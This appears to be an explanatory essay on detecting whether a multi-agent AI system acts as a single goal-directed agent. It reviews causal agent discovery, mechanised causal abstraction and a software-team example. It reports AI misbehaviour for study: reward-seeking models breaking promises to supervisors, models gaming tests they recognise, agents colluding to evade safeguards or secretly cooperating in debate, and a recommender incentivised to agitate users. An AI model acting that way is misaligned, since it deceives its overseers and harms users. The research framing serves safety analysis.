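# Testing whether a multi-agent AI system behaves as one coherent goal-directed agent

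## What would make a group of AI agents a single agent?

An AI agent is a program that observes some of its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Several agents form a multi-agent system when each has its own inputs and actions and they affect one another or a shared environment. In many recent systems the members are language-model agents, which are language models that a developer has given a role, some tools and the ability to take a series of actions. A multi-agent system is a collective agent if describing it as if it were one agent with one goal predicts its behavior about as well as a much longer description of each member. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular system meets this definition, because agents with the same instructions may still work against one another.

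The answer matters for safety because a group can have a goal that none of its members has, and inspecting the members one by one will not reveal it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) warn in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" of this kind. They also mention that agents might combine individually harmless abilities to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organisations.

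### A team of four, and some terms

A software team might consist of four language-model agents. A planner reads a customer's request and divides up the work, two coders each write part of the program, and a reviewer reads the code and either merges it into the product or sends it back. The four share a fixed computing budget of 100 units, and every plan, draft and review uses some of it.

Each member has a policy, a possibly random rule for picking an action given what it observes. The reviewer's policy might be to merge whatever passes the tests, or to merge it nine times out of ten. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose 30 units of the budget remain, and shipping the program as it stands has a utility of 6. Adding one more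 feature would raise that to 10, but there is an even chance that the budget runs out first and nothing ships, which has a utility of 0. The expected utility of adding the feature is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the planner should ship. If the chance of success were 0.7, the expected utility would be 7 and the planner should add the feature. A goal-directed agent makes that switch, because the outcome explains its action and the action changes when a different one would bring the outcome about.

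A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. For the team, arrows run from the request to the plan, from the plan to the two drafts, from the drafts to the review, and from the review to the finished program. The budget has an arrow to every step. An intervention sets one of these variables, or the rule that determines it, from outside to see what changes as a result. For example, an experimenter might cut the budget to 50 units and change nothing else. This is better than waiting for low-budget days, because customers with small budgets may also make small requests. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses causal models for a related reason, because pursuing a goal means having a particular causal effect on the environment.

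### Prediction as the criterion

The criterion for agency best suited to experiment comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we reason from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its maker built it to do, which is how we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without opening the case. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predict that it will act to further those desires given those beliefs. People playing chess against a computer do this to narrow the many legal moves down to a handful of likely ones. For Dennett, all it takes to be an intentional system is that this method predicts the thing's behaviour reliably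 and over a wide range.

Dennett denies that this makes agency depend on the observer. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, with the same effect on the market.

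An observer could look for this kind of substitution in the software team when the first coder crashes halfway through a module. An observer who takes the design stance sees from the workflow that the second coder is assigned to other work, and predicts that the module will stay unfinished. An observer who treats the team as one agent aiming at a working program predicts that the module will get written, without knowing which member will write it. The team is one agent to the extent that the second prediction keeps coming true across many different breakdowns, and a pipeline if the first one does instead.

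Jørgensen and colleagues apply Dennett's criterion to groups, using a formal definition based on causal models. Their opening example is the actor-critic algorithm, a common way of training an AI system by trial and error. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward an action will bring, and the actor aims to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part aims for the reward itself, but the pair behaves like a single agent that maximises reward.

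In a published dialogue with the language model Claude, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks what separates a real higher-level agent from "just a bunch of agents hanging out together". Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory answer and falls back on Dennett's approach, which is to see whether it is useful to model the collective as an agent. Kulveit is interested in cases where it is useful to model both the members and the whole as agents at the same time.

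A toy model in a comment under the dialogue shows how two agents' individual decisions can each count as intentional while their joint decision does not. The model counts a decision as intentional only if some belief and some utility function make it the single best decision available. Suppose two agents each flip a fair coin to choose between two moves. Each agent's decision can qualify on its own. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ, so an agent that expects its opponent to anticipate any fixed move does best to randomise. The joint decision cannot qualify, because its expected utility is the average of the utilities assigned to the four joint outcomes. That average never exceeds the largest of the four, so some fixed pair of moves does at least as well.

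### Accounts that look inside the group

For some philosophers, predictive success is only evidence of agency. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on a 2011 book with Philip Pettit and gives a functional account in which an agent has representations of how things are, motivations that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. In the software team, the representation might be a shared board showing which tests pass, the motivation a ranked list of requirements, and the capacity the power to merge code. List regards being interpretable as an agent as good evidence that something meets these conditions, but not as what makes it an agent.

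On this view, a group's attitudes can differ from those of every member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of three colleagues deciding whether to take the train from a Chicago airport. They agree to take it if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each colleague thinks it fails a different condition, so each is against taking it. But each condition gets two votes out of three, so a group that reasons from its votes on the conditions will take the train. Pettit thinks groups that decide this way have minds of their own.

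Moen objects in *Redundant Group Agency* that such procedures invite strategic voting. The colleague who finds the train too slow can block the plan by pretending to find it unsafe as well. The group then holds that the train is unsafe, although two of its three members believe it is safe, and only an observer who treats the members as separate agents would have predicted this. Moen concludes that treating a group as an agent reliably predicts its behavior only under ideal circumstances. That seems too hasty as a case against group agency in general, but it indicates where to expect failures. A team whose members gain by misreporting to one another should do badly on a test of unity, and researchers can measure whether language-model agents misreport in this way.

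On other accounts, whether people act together depends on what they intend. John Searle gives an example, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which people scattered about a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. In another version, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act together, which Searle explains by saying that each of them has an intention of the form "we are doing this". Michael Bratman adds that the participants must intend their detailed plans to fit together, so two people do not share an intention to paint a house if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Margaret Gilbert requires a joint commitment, which no participant can cancel alone.

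Shared intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency in the predictive sense. A team may be predictable as one agent even if its coder, whose instructions mention a single function, has no intention about the product. Similarly, a country may be predictable as one agent even if a graduate student on a space-race grant cares only about a career and a mortgage. List does not count striking workers, or villagers who cooperate on a public good, as group agents, though they may well share intentions. The predictive criterion also has a practical advantage for AI systems, because an experimenter can apply it without first settling whether a language model has intentions.

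### Unity, skill and alignment

Acting as one agent is different from performing well as a group and from doing what the designer wanted. Any of the three can occur without the other two, although they are easy to confuse.

Suppose the four agents jointly try to get as many changes merged as possible, moving effort to whichever look likeliest to get through, but are bad at it. That single goal still predicts what the team does, even though its output is poor and the designer had asked for a working program. MacDermott and colleagues also separate goal-directedness from competence. On their measure, a mouse that heads for the cheese only 80% of the time is still goal-directed to some degree, and a mouse that always runs the wrong way is as goal-directed as one that always runs towards the cheese, because the position of the cheese predicts its movements perfectly. They concede that one might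 prefer to give the second mouse a negative score. List likewise treats the company behind the Herald of Free Enterprise as an agent, although an inquiry found terrible safety procedures after the ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people.

If each of the four coders instead has its own queue of bugs and its own score, the team might fix nearly every bug and beat every rival team, while each coder rewrites shared code to suit its own queue, which the designer had forbidden. The team would be skilled but neither unified nor aligned, because one joint goal would predict its behavior no better than four separate goals, and the coders would be breaking the designer's rule. Collective intelligence scores, which rate a group's performance over many kinds of task, measure this kind of skill.

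In an example of alignment alone, a designer wants four independent opinions on the cause of a fault and tells four agents not to confer. They comply and each reports what it found, but all four are wrong.

### The triviality problem

The predictive criterion as stated so far is incomplete, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, one could define a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of events logged in one run of the software team and 0 to every other sequence. By this standard, the team did as well as it could even if it crashed, duplicated its work and wasted its budget. Even random behaviour maximises a constant function, which gives every outcome the same number, since all policies then tie for best.

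Even a creature that only twitches maximises expected utility under a suitable utility function, as AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes. The AI researcher Rohin Shah built an argument on this observation. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore does not make a system goal-directed. Both pieces reply to Shah that consistent preferences have more to do with goals than his argument suggests, but neither disputes the first premise.

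Dennett illustrated the difficulty early on with the lectern in a lecture room. One can say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew it would not move, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit.

Formal definitions of an agent need a condition that excludes objects like the lectern. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the rules that govern the rest of the system. This excludes the lectern, but the condition is weak, because a coder that changed its habits for no reason would still meet it if assigned a constant utility function. The toy model with the coins excludes constant functions because it requires a single best decision. However, it allows the utility function built from the log,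 so any team that acts without randomness counts as a collective agent.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that a purely behavioural definition, unless qualified, also makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. The software team cannot affect whether it rains tomorrow, so whatever it does counts as doing as much as it can to bring about rain. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring a goal on how much better it predicts the system's actions than random choice does. If no action makes rain more likely, the goal of rain favours no action over another, so it scores zero.

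A usable test therefore has to restrict the allowed goals before anyone looks at the data, and it has to predict behaviour that wasn't used to choose the goal. For the software team, the permitted utility functions might depend only on the number of working features and the remaining budget, not on the whole history of the run. The experimenter picks the function that best fits runs with a budget of 100 units, fixes it, and then cuts the budget to 50. The function built from the log can't be used to predict what the team will do now, because no run with the smaller budget can match the log and every course of action scores 0. The goal of building as many working features as possible predicts that the team will drop the expensive optional feature early and spend its budget on the cheap ones. If the team instead carries on with the old plan and runs out of budget halfway, that goal has failed,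 and the experimenter may not go back and choose another that fits.

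## Can causal experiments find which parts of a system are agents?

Cutting the software team's budget tests a goal that the experimenter has already picked. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses changes of this kind to find out which parts of a system are agents and what each of them is aiming for. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

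The rock is a problem for an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and others, which counts a system as an agent if knowing its objective allows a much shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so something optimal by accident could qualify. They add that the definition can't work for a system with very few possible behaviours, such as one that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description is already about as short as it can be.

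### Rules and the arrows between them

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. An ordinary causal graph has three variables, with arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

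A mechanised causal graph adds a variable for the rule behind each of these. The rule behind the choice is the mouse's policy, the rule behind the position is how the ice behaves, and the rule behind the outcome is where the cheese tends to be. Each rule has an arrow to its own variable, and rules can also have arrows to one another. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap and the mouse starts going left. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the cheese's rule to the mouse's policy, even though the mouse chooses before it gets any cheese. The experimenter is looking for arrows like this, from the consequences of an action back to the policy.

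The mouse must be able to find out about a rule change, so the experimenter applies the change in every trial, waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled, and then observes many trials. Carrying the mouse to the left-hand square in a single trial changes only an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt its policy.

The mouse also responds to changes in the ice, but presumably not because it prefers one square to another. To separate ends from means, the experimenter disconnects a variable from whatever it normally affects and repeats the changes.

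| Change made in every trial | Chance of cheese after going right | Chance of cheese after going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| Cheese is on the right 10% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Same ice, but the mouse gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up | 0.5 | 0.5 | No reason to switch |
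| Cheese is on the right 10% of the time, but a coin decides where the mouse ends up | 0.5 | 0.5 | No reason to switch |

When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse ignores changes to the ice, so position was only a means to the cheese. When its choice no longer affects anything, the mouse also ignores changes to the cheese's location, so it was responding because of its choice's consequences. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between rules terminal if the response persists when the experimenter removes the effects of the variable whose rule is changing, but disappears when the experimenter removes the effects of the choice. The arrow from the cheese's rule meets both conditions, while the arrow from the ice's rule fails the first.

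A thermostat alone is a plain mechanism under this test, not an agent, because its rule stays the same when the effects of its actions change. Temperature is only an input to that rule. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so they count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat AI systems trained by trial and error the same way. The finished policy is usually frozen and would not adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

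### From experiments to a game graph and back

Three algorithms make this precise. One of them, Mechanised Causal Graph Discovery, draws the graph from experimental results. For each ordered pair of variables, including the rules, it holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the probabilities for the second change. If they change under any setting of the remaining variables, it draws an arrow from the first to the second. It then applies the two checks to every arrow between rules and labels the terminal ones.

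Agency Identification turns the labelled graph into a game graph, which shows who makes which decisions and what they want. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its rule, a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its rule, and a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows get the same colour to show that they belong to the same agent. In the example, the mouse's choice is classified as a decision, the cheese as a utility and the position as chance.

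Mechanism Identification does the reverse, starting from a game graph. It gives every variable a rule and finds which rules could affect the best policy for each decision. It then draws an arrow from each of those rules to that policy. An arrow is terminal if it comes from the rule for one of the agent's own utilities and the decision can affect that utility without going through another of the agent's utilities.

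Kenton and colleagues prove that graph discovery followed by agency identification recovers the true game graph under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected piece, separate from those of other agents.
- Every agent plays a best response in every situation, including after every intervention.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one, so that it never switches without a reason.
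- Only the rules behind decisions receive terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way whatever.

The procedure still finds the decisions under weaker conditions, as long as the graph includes something the agent cares about and the agent can respond to changes in how to get it. However, it may also label other variables as decisions.

Under the same assumptions, converting a game graph into a mechanised graph and back always returns the original. Converting a mechanised graph into a game graph and back can lose information. For example, a recommendation system might aim for clicks as predicted by a model of its users that was built from data on how people reacted to earlier recommendations. The rule that determines predicted clicks then depends on how recommendations change people's opinions. A game graph can't include an arrow for this dependence,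 so an analyst who used only the game graph could wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence opinions.

Kenton and colleagues consider the assumption about connected pieces restrictive and the others more benign. For language-model agents, the best-response assumption looks at least as doubtful. A member of the software team might aim to ship working code but fail to work out what a change in the workflow implies, and the procedure would then classify it as a mechanism.

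### Testing the software team

The reviewer is the easiest team member to test. As with the rewired heater, the experimenter can swap the consequences of the reviewer's verdicts in every run, so that a pass sends the draft back to the coder and a rejection merges it into the product. A reviewer that aims to get working code into the product should start rejecting good drafts, whereas one that only applies a checklist will keep passing them.

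The reviewer's policy has responded if its verdicts on the same drafts change, for example if it passes 90% of good drafts before the swap and 20% of them afterwards. A lower pass rate doesn't count if the only cause is worse code from the coders, so the experimenter has to hold the other members fixed, such as by replaying recorded plans and drafts. Language models also vary from run to run, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence of a response. By the usual statistical standards, telling a pass rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 runs under each condition.

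The same two checks then apply. First, if the customer pays for working code, the experimenter can make the payment independent of the product and repeat the swap. A reviewer that still responds is aiming for working code, and one that stops was aiming for the payment. Second, the experimenter can choose at random what gets merged and vary the odds. The verdict then doesn't affect what gets merged, so a reviewer that acts for the sake of the product has no reason to respond. If its pass rate still changes, the cause is something other than the verdict's consequences, such as the wording of the notice about the new odds.

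To test the planner and the coders, experimenters must change the consequences of a plan or a draft. If each coder responds only to what happens to its own bug queue, the game graph will show the coders as separate agents with separate utilities.

### How the agents learn of the change

The reviewer can respond to the swap only if it has a way to learn about it. If nobody mentions the swap and the reviewer remembers nothing between runs, its verdicts cannot change, and it will look like a thermostat. If it can read the logs of earlier runs, it can learn as the mouse does. An announcement in the prompt might change its behaviour at once. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, places language models in the highest of Dennett's four classes of adaptive creature, those that learn from others, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt.

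Almost any trainable system, even a simple spam filter, would change its verdicts if it were retrained under the swapped rules. If the reviewer's verdicts change after retraining, that shows only that the reviewer together with its training is an agent. It is weak evidence of how the deployed reviewer would behave if the workflow changed without retraining, which is usually what matters for safety.

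Prompting is closer to the right test, although an announcement could be seen as just another input to a fixed rule, as temperature is to the thermostat. The formal definition allows either description, depending on whether the graph includes the announcement as an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would adapt if suitably informed, for example in plain language, and it seems fair to treat language models the same way.

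A more practical difficulty is that the model may not believe the announcement, or may recognise it as a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by training beliefs into the model. The researchers wanted to know whether a model acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, one set describing a grader that rewards finishing tasks and the other a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

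One version tested came from late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The copy of this version that had read about rewards for finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both copies of the earlier version broke the promise much less often than the model had before reading any documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two copies with each other is therefore more informative than comparing either with the original. Because the documents described rewards without giving any, the gap between the copies is also better evidence about the model's existing dispositions than retraining on the task would be.

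Højmark and colleagues studied single models, but an experimenter could train two copies of the reviewer on documents that describe opposite consequences of a pass. If all four members run on the same underlying model, the experimenter must also decide how many of them to change. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that this choice affects which arrows the graph needs. Changing how the code runs in only one of two identical programs doesn't affect the other's policy. Changing how it runs everywhere alters both policies, and in that case the graph needs an arrow from one policy to the other.

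### Variables, cost and merging

The procedure takes the list of variables as given, and a different list can produce different agents. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out the reading instead. Similarly, a graph of the software team without the reviewer's verdict might show the merged program as a decision. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency in general depends on such choices, which also include where to draw the agent's boundary and what counts as pursuing a goal or adapting.

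Someone also has to decide which variables are rules. In the comments on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), an Alignment Forum summary of the work, Ryan Carey argues that this may have no right answer for a physical system, and asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replies that repetition separates rules from events. If a program repeatedly picks a slot machine and sees the payout, its policy in one round depends on what happened in the round before. Leaving out the earlier round's events and merging the two rounds' rules gives an arrow from the payout rule to the policy. One difficulty, raised in a reader's critique of DeepMind's *Discovering Agents* (a copy of the summary on another site), is that agents able to reflect can change their policy after a single event. A reviewer that reads about a security breach halfway through a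 job might apply stricter standards from the next draft onwards. Everitt's answer should work best for agents that settle into a policy and keep it for a whole run.

The number of experiments is another obstacle. zac_kenton estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly the number of pairs, but the published algorithm also goes through every setting of the other variables. The software team has seven ordinary variables (the request, the budget, the plan, two drafts, the review and the finished program) and so fourteen in all. Even with two settings for each, a full search needs 14 × 2¹³ = 114,688 experiments, or about 23 million runs of the team at 200 runs per experiment. An experimenter who trusts the workflow diagram can skip most of these and test only the arrows into the four policies. Everitt thinks the main value of the work is conceptual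 and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist.

The algorithm gives only a yes or no answer for each arrow. A reviewer whose pass rate falls from 90% to 85% gets the same arrow as one whose rate falls to 20%. A reviewer that adapts in the wrong direction also gets that arrow, because the algorithm checks only whether behavior changes, not whether it improves. Graded measures of goal-directedness address this.

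For a team, the most serious gap is that the procedure doesn't establish when several agents amount to one. If all four members aim for the same working program, terminal arrows connect them all and the procedure gives them the same colour, as if they were one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error. In their example, a robot helps a person and shares the person's utility function, and the procedure wrongly merges the two into a single agent. Two coders who both want a working program can still both write the same module because neither expects the other to do it.

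Describing the system in less detail can also change the number of agents found. zac_kenton expects that a description with fewer, coarser variables would still show whether a system contains any agents, but not how many. The actor and critic are two agents in a detailed graph, but Kenton and colleagues accept a coarser graph in which they are one. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for why the coarser graph is legitimate.

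## When can several agents be modelled as one?

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument for treating the actor and critic as one agent. By their criterion, a single-agent model can replace a multi-agent one if the two make matching predictions about the effects of interventions. Agents with identical goals can still fail this criterion, as a pair in one of their examples does.

### Two routes to the same answer

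The criterion is a form of causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model predicts the same results as a detailed one under matching interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every vote. The simple model divides the voters into three groups of 33, with one variable for each group's votes and another for which side wins. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way.

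An analyst can work out the effect of an advertisement by running it in the detailed model and adding up the votes in each group, or by running it in the simple model, which gives the group totals directly. The simple model is a valid summary if both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention under consideration. Here the only interventions are on the advertisements. Forcing the third voter to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the simple model, which has no variable for that voter.

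Some summaries fail because the effect of changing them depends on which of their parts change. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. The total combines two types of cholesterol, one of which raises the risk while the other lowers it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. A software team's total budget could fail in the same way if each member had its own allowance. Taking 20 units from the reviewer might let bugs through, while taking 20 units from the planner might change nothing.

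For the team with a shared budget, the detailed model contains four policies. The simple model contains one agent that controls the plan, both drafts and the review, and whose goal is to produce as many working features as possible. Suppose this agent would build three features with a budget of 50 units. The experimenter cuts the real team's budget to 50, runs it and counts the working features. The two routes agree on this intervention if the team also finishes three features, and disagree if it finishes only one because both coders wrote the same module.

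### The definitions

Earlier work on causal abstraction dealt with models without interacting agents. Jørgensen and colleagues extend it to mechanised causal graphs, in which the rule that determines each variable is itself a variable. For one member of a group, *s* is a policy it could adopt, *c* is its context, meaning the rules that determine everything else, and *f*(*c*) is the policy it adopts in that context.

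A rationality relation lists the policies that would be rational in each context for an agent with a given utility function. If *R*(*c*) is the list for context *c*, the member responds rationally when

*f*(*c*) ∈ *R*(*c*) for every context *c*.

The relation must list at least one policy for each context but can otherwise express any idea of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, which lists the policies that maximise expected utility given what everyone else does. With *U* for the utility function and E for the expected value, a policy *s* is a best response in context *c* when

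E[*U* | *s*, *c*] ≥ E[*U* | *s*′, *c*] for every alternative policy *s*′.

An agent, in this framework, is anything that responds rationally under some chosen relation and utility function. It is non-trivial if its behaviour also differs between at least two contexts. Writing P(*a* | *o*; *c*) for the probability that it takes action *a* after observing *o* when the context is *c*, this means that

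P(*a* | *o*; *c*) ≠ P(*a* | *o*; *c*′) for some *a* and *o* and some pair of contexts *c* and *c*′.

Jørgensen and colleagues treat utilities as functions of the model's variables, whereas Kenton and colleagues made them separate variables. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents who care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. If the agents' utilities were separate variables, they would be linked by logic instead of cause and effect, so an experimenter could not change one while holding the other fixed.

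A system may settle in several ways, because each member's policy can depend on the others'. In the game battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. If both play best responses, they may both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each go to their own favourite with probability 2/3. Each of these is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing policy alone.

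To compare a detailed model with a simple one, the modeller first decides which detailed variables belong to which simple variable, without assigning any detailed variable twice. A value mapping, τ, then translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, for example by counting working features. An intervention mapping, ω, translates changes to the detailed rules into changes to the simple rules. Write Low(*y*) for the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the detailed model can settle into after intervention *y*, and High for the same thing in the simple model. The simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if

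τ(Low(*y*)) = High(ω(*y*)) for every intervention *y* that ω translates.

Under this condition, intervening and then summarising (the left side) must give the same result as summarising and then intervening (the right side). Leaving everything alone counts as an intervention, so the models must also match when the system is undisturbed. A modeller could easily meet the condition by translating hardly any interventions, so a strong mechanised abstraction also requires every possible setting of the simple model's rules to correspond to some intervention on the detailed model.

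### The actor and the critic

Suppose a website shows each visitor either a news article or an outrage post. The visitor ends up calm or agitated and may then click on an advertisement. The click is the reward. News articles leave 30% of visitors agitated, and outrage posts leave 90% agitated. Calm visitors click 20% of the time, and agitated visitors click 80% of the time.

The critic's goal is to rate each option accurately, so its best response is to rate each at its true chance of a click. This is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 for a news article and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 for an outrage post. The actor's goal is to pick the option with the higher rating, so it shows the outrage post. If visitors' behaviour changes, the ratings change, and the actor picks whichever option is then rated higher.

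| Change | Rating of news article | Rating of outrage post | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.74 | Outrage post |
| Calm visitors click 80% of the time and agitated ones 20% | 0.62 | 0.26 | News article |
| Outrage posts agitate only 10% of visitors | 0.38 | 0.26 | News article |

A single agent whose goal was clicks would calculate the same chances and make the same choice in every row. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the probabilities. Their simple model leaves out the critic and keeps the action, the visitor's state and the reward unchanged. It is a strong mechanised abstraction of the detailed model, and its one agent plays a best response with the reward as its utility.

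The one-agent model also reveals a safety problem, since the agent has an incentive to agitate visitors to get clicks. Examining the parts separately can hide this incentive. The actor's goal is a high rating, which depends on the option it picks and not on what the visitor does afterwards, and the critic's only goal is to be right. Kenton and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with pointing out a version of this problem. A reasonable-looking diagram in which only the critic is an agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the visitor's state or the reward.

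The proof assumes that the critic is always accurate. If its ratings were out of date, the actor would keep showing outrage posts after agitated visitors had stopped clicking, and the one-agent model would predict the wrong choice. The intervention mapping also leaves out the critic. An attacker who altered the ratings could make the actor show anything, and the one-agent model has no variable to represent this.

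Left-out variables are a common weakness of causal summaries. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring a summary on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a computer processor. For each system they built a correct summary and several deliberately broken ones. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the correct summaries from the broken ones, and only when they included a check that scrambles the left-out variables to see whether the summarised outcome changes.

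The actor-critic model would fail that check, because scrambling the ratings changes what the actor shows. This failure is a serious objection to using the model to predict what happens when somebody tampers with the critic, but not to using it to predict how the website will respond to a change in its visitors.

### A shared goal is not enough

In Jørgensen and colleagues' counterexample, two agents receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. For example, two coders might each choose between writing for the old version of an interface (0) and the new one (1). Their product works only if they choose the same version, and it works better with the new one.

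| | Second coder uses old version | Second coder uses new version |
|---|---|---|
| First coder uses old version | 1 | 0 |
| First coder uses new version | 0 | 2 |

If the second coder uses the old version, the first coder's best response is also to use the old version, since switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. The same is true for the second coder, so the pair can settle on the old version even though both would prefer to use the new one. They can also settle on the new version. A single agent that controlled both choices would have only one optimal choice, which is the new version for both. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes and the simple model has one, which violates the matching condition.

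The result changes if the coders use what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. A first mover assumes that the other agents will adapt to its choice, and picks the option that is best once they have. The first coder expects the second to match its choice, which would give a payoff of 1 for the old version and 2 for the new one. It therefore chooses the new version whatever the second coder is doing now. The second coder reasons the same way, so the only stable outcome is that both use the new version, and the one-agent model is a strong mechanised abstraction.

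First-mover reasoning requires correct beliefs about which other parts of the system are agents and what they want. If the first coder switches because it expects the second to follow, but the second is a script that always uses the old version, the payoff falls to 0. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that other kinds of rationality may be especially relevant to AI agents, which may interact with copies of themselves or have access to one another's parameters. Two copies of one model might each expect the other to reason the same way, and so both switch from the old version without discussing it.

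Whether two coders behave like a single agent depends on their payoffs as well as their reasoning. Suppose each coder adds 1 to the shared payoff by using the new version, whatever the other does. Both will then use it, as a single agent would want, even if each only plays an ordinary best response. To reveal that the coders can get stuck on the old version, an experiment should also include payoffs that reward matching. Some runs should start with both coders on the old version, because a pair that starts on the new one will look like a single agent in every run.

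Kenton and colleagues' procedure wrongly merges agents that share a utility, and they hoped later work would find a way to tell such agents apart. The matching condition distinguishes the coders who play best responses, but not agents whose only stable outcome is the one a single agent would choose.

### Ruling out a higher-level agent

For some systems the aim is to show that a group is not a collective agent. In AI safety via debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, and the method fails if they secretly cooperate. Proposition 16 in Jørgensen and colleagues is a first step towards such a guarantee. It applies to a decision in the simple model that stands for the actions of one or more members, where the simple model is a strong mechanised abstraction. The decision cannot be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

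- The members' rules respond to nothing, so that *f*(*c*) is the same policy in every context.
- The summary of the variables that directly affect the decision loses no information, so that τ never gives two different detailed values the same summary. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective.

The proof takes any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each context corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model. The members keep the same rules under both interventions, so they react to any given observation in the same way. The summary never merges different observations, so the summarised reactions are also the same. By the matching condition, the decision in the simple model then behaves identically in both contexts, which is the definition of trivial.

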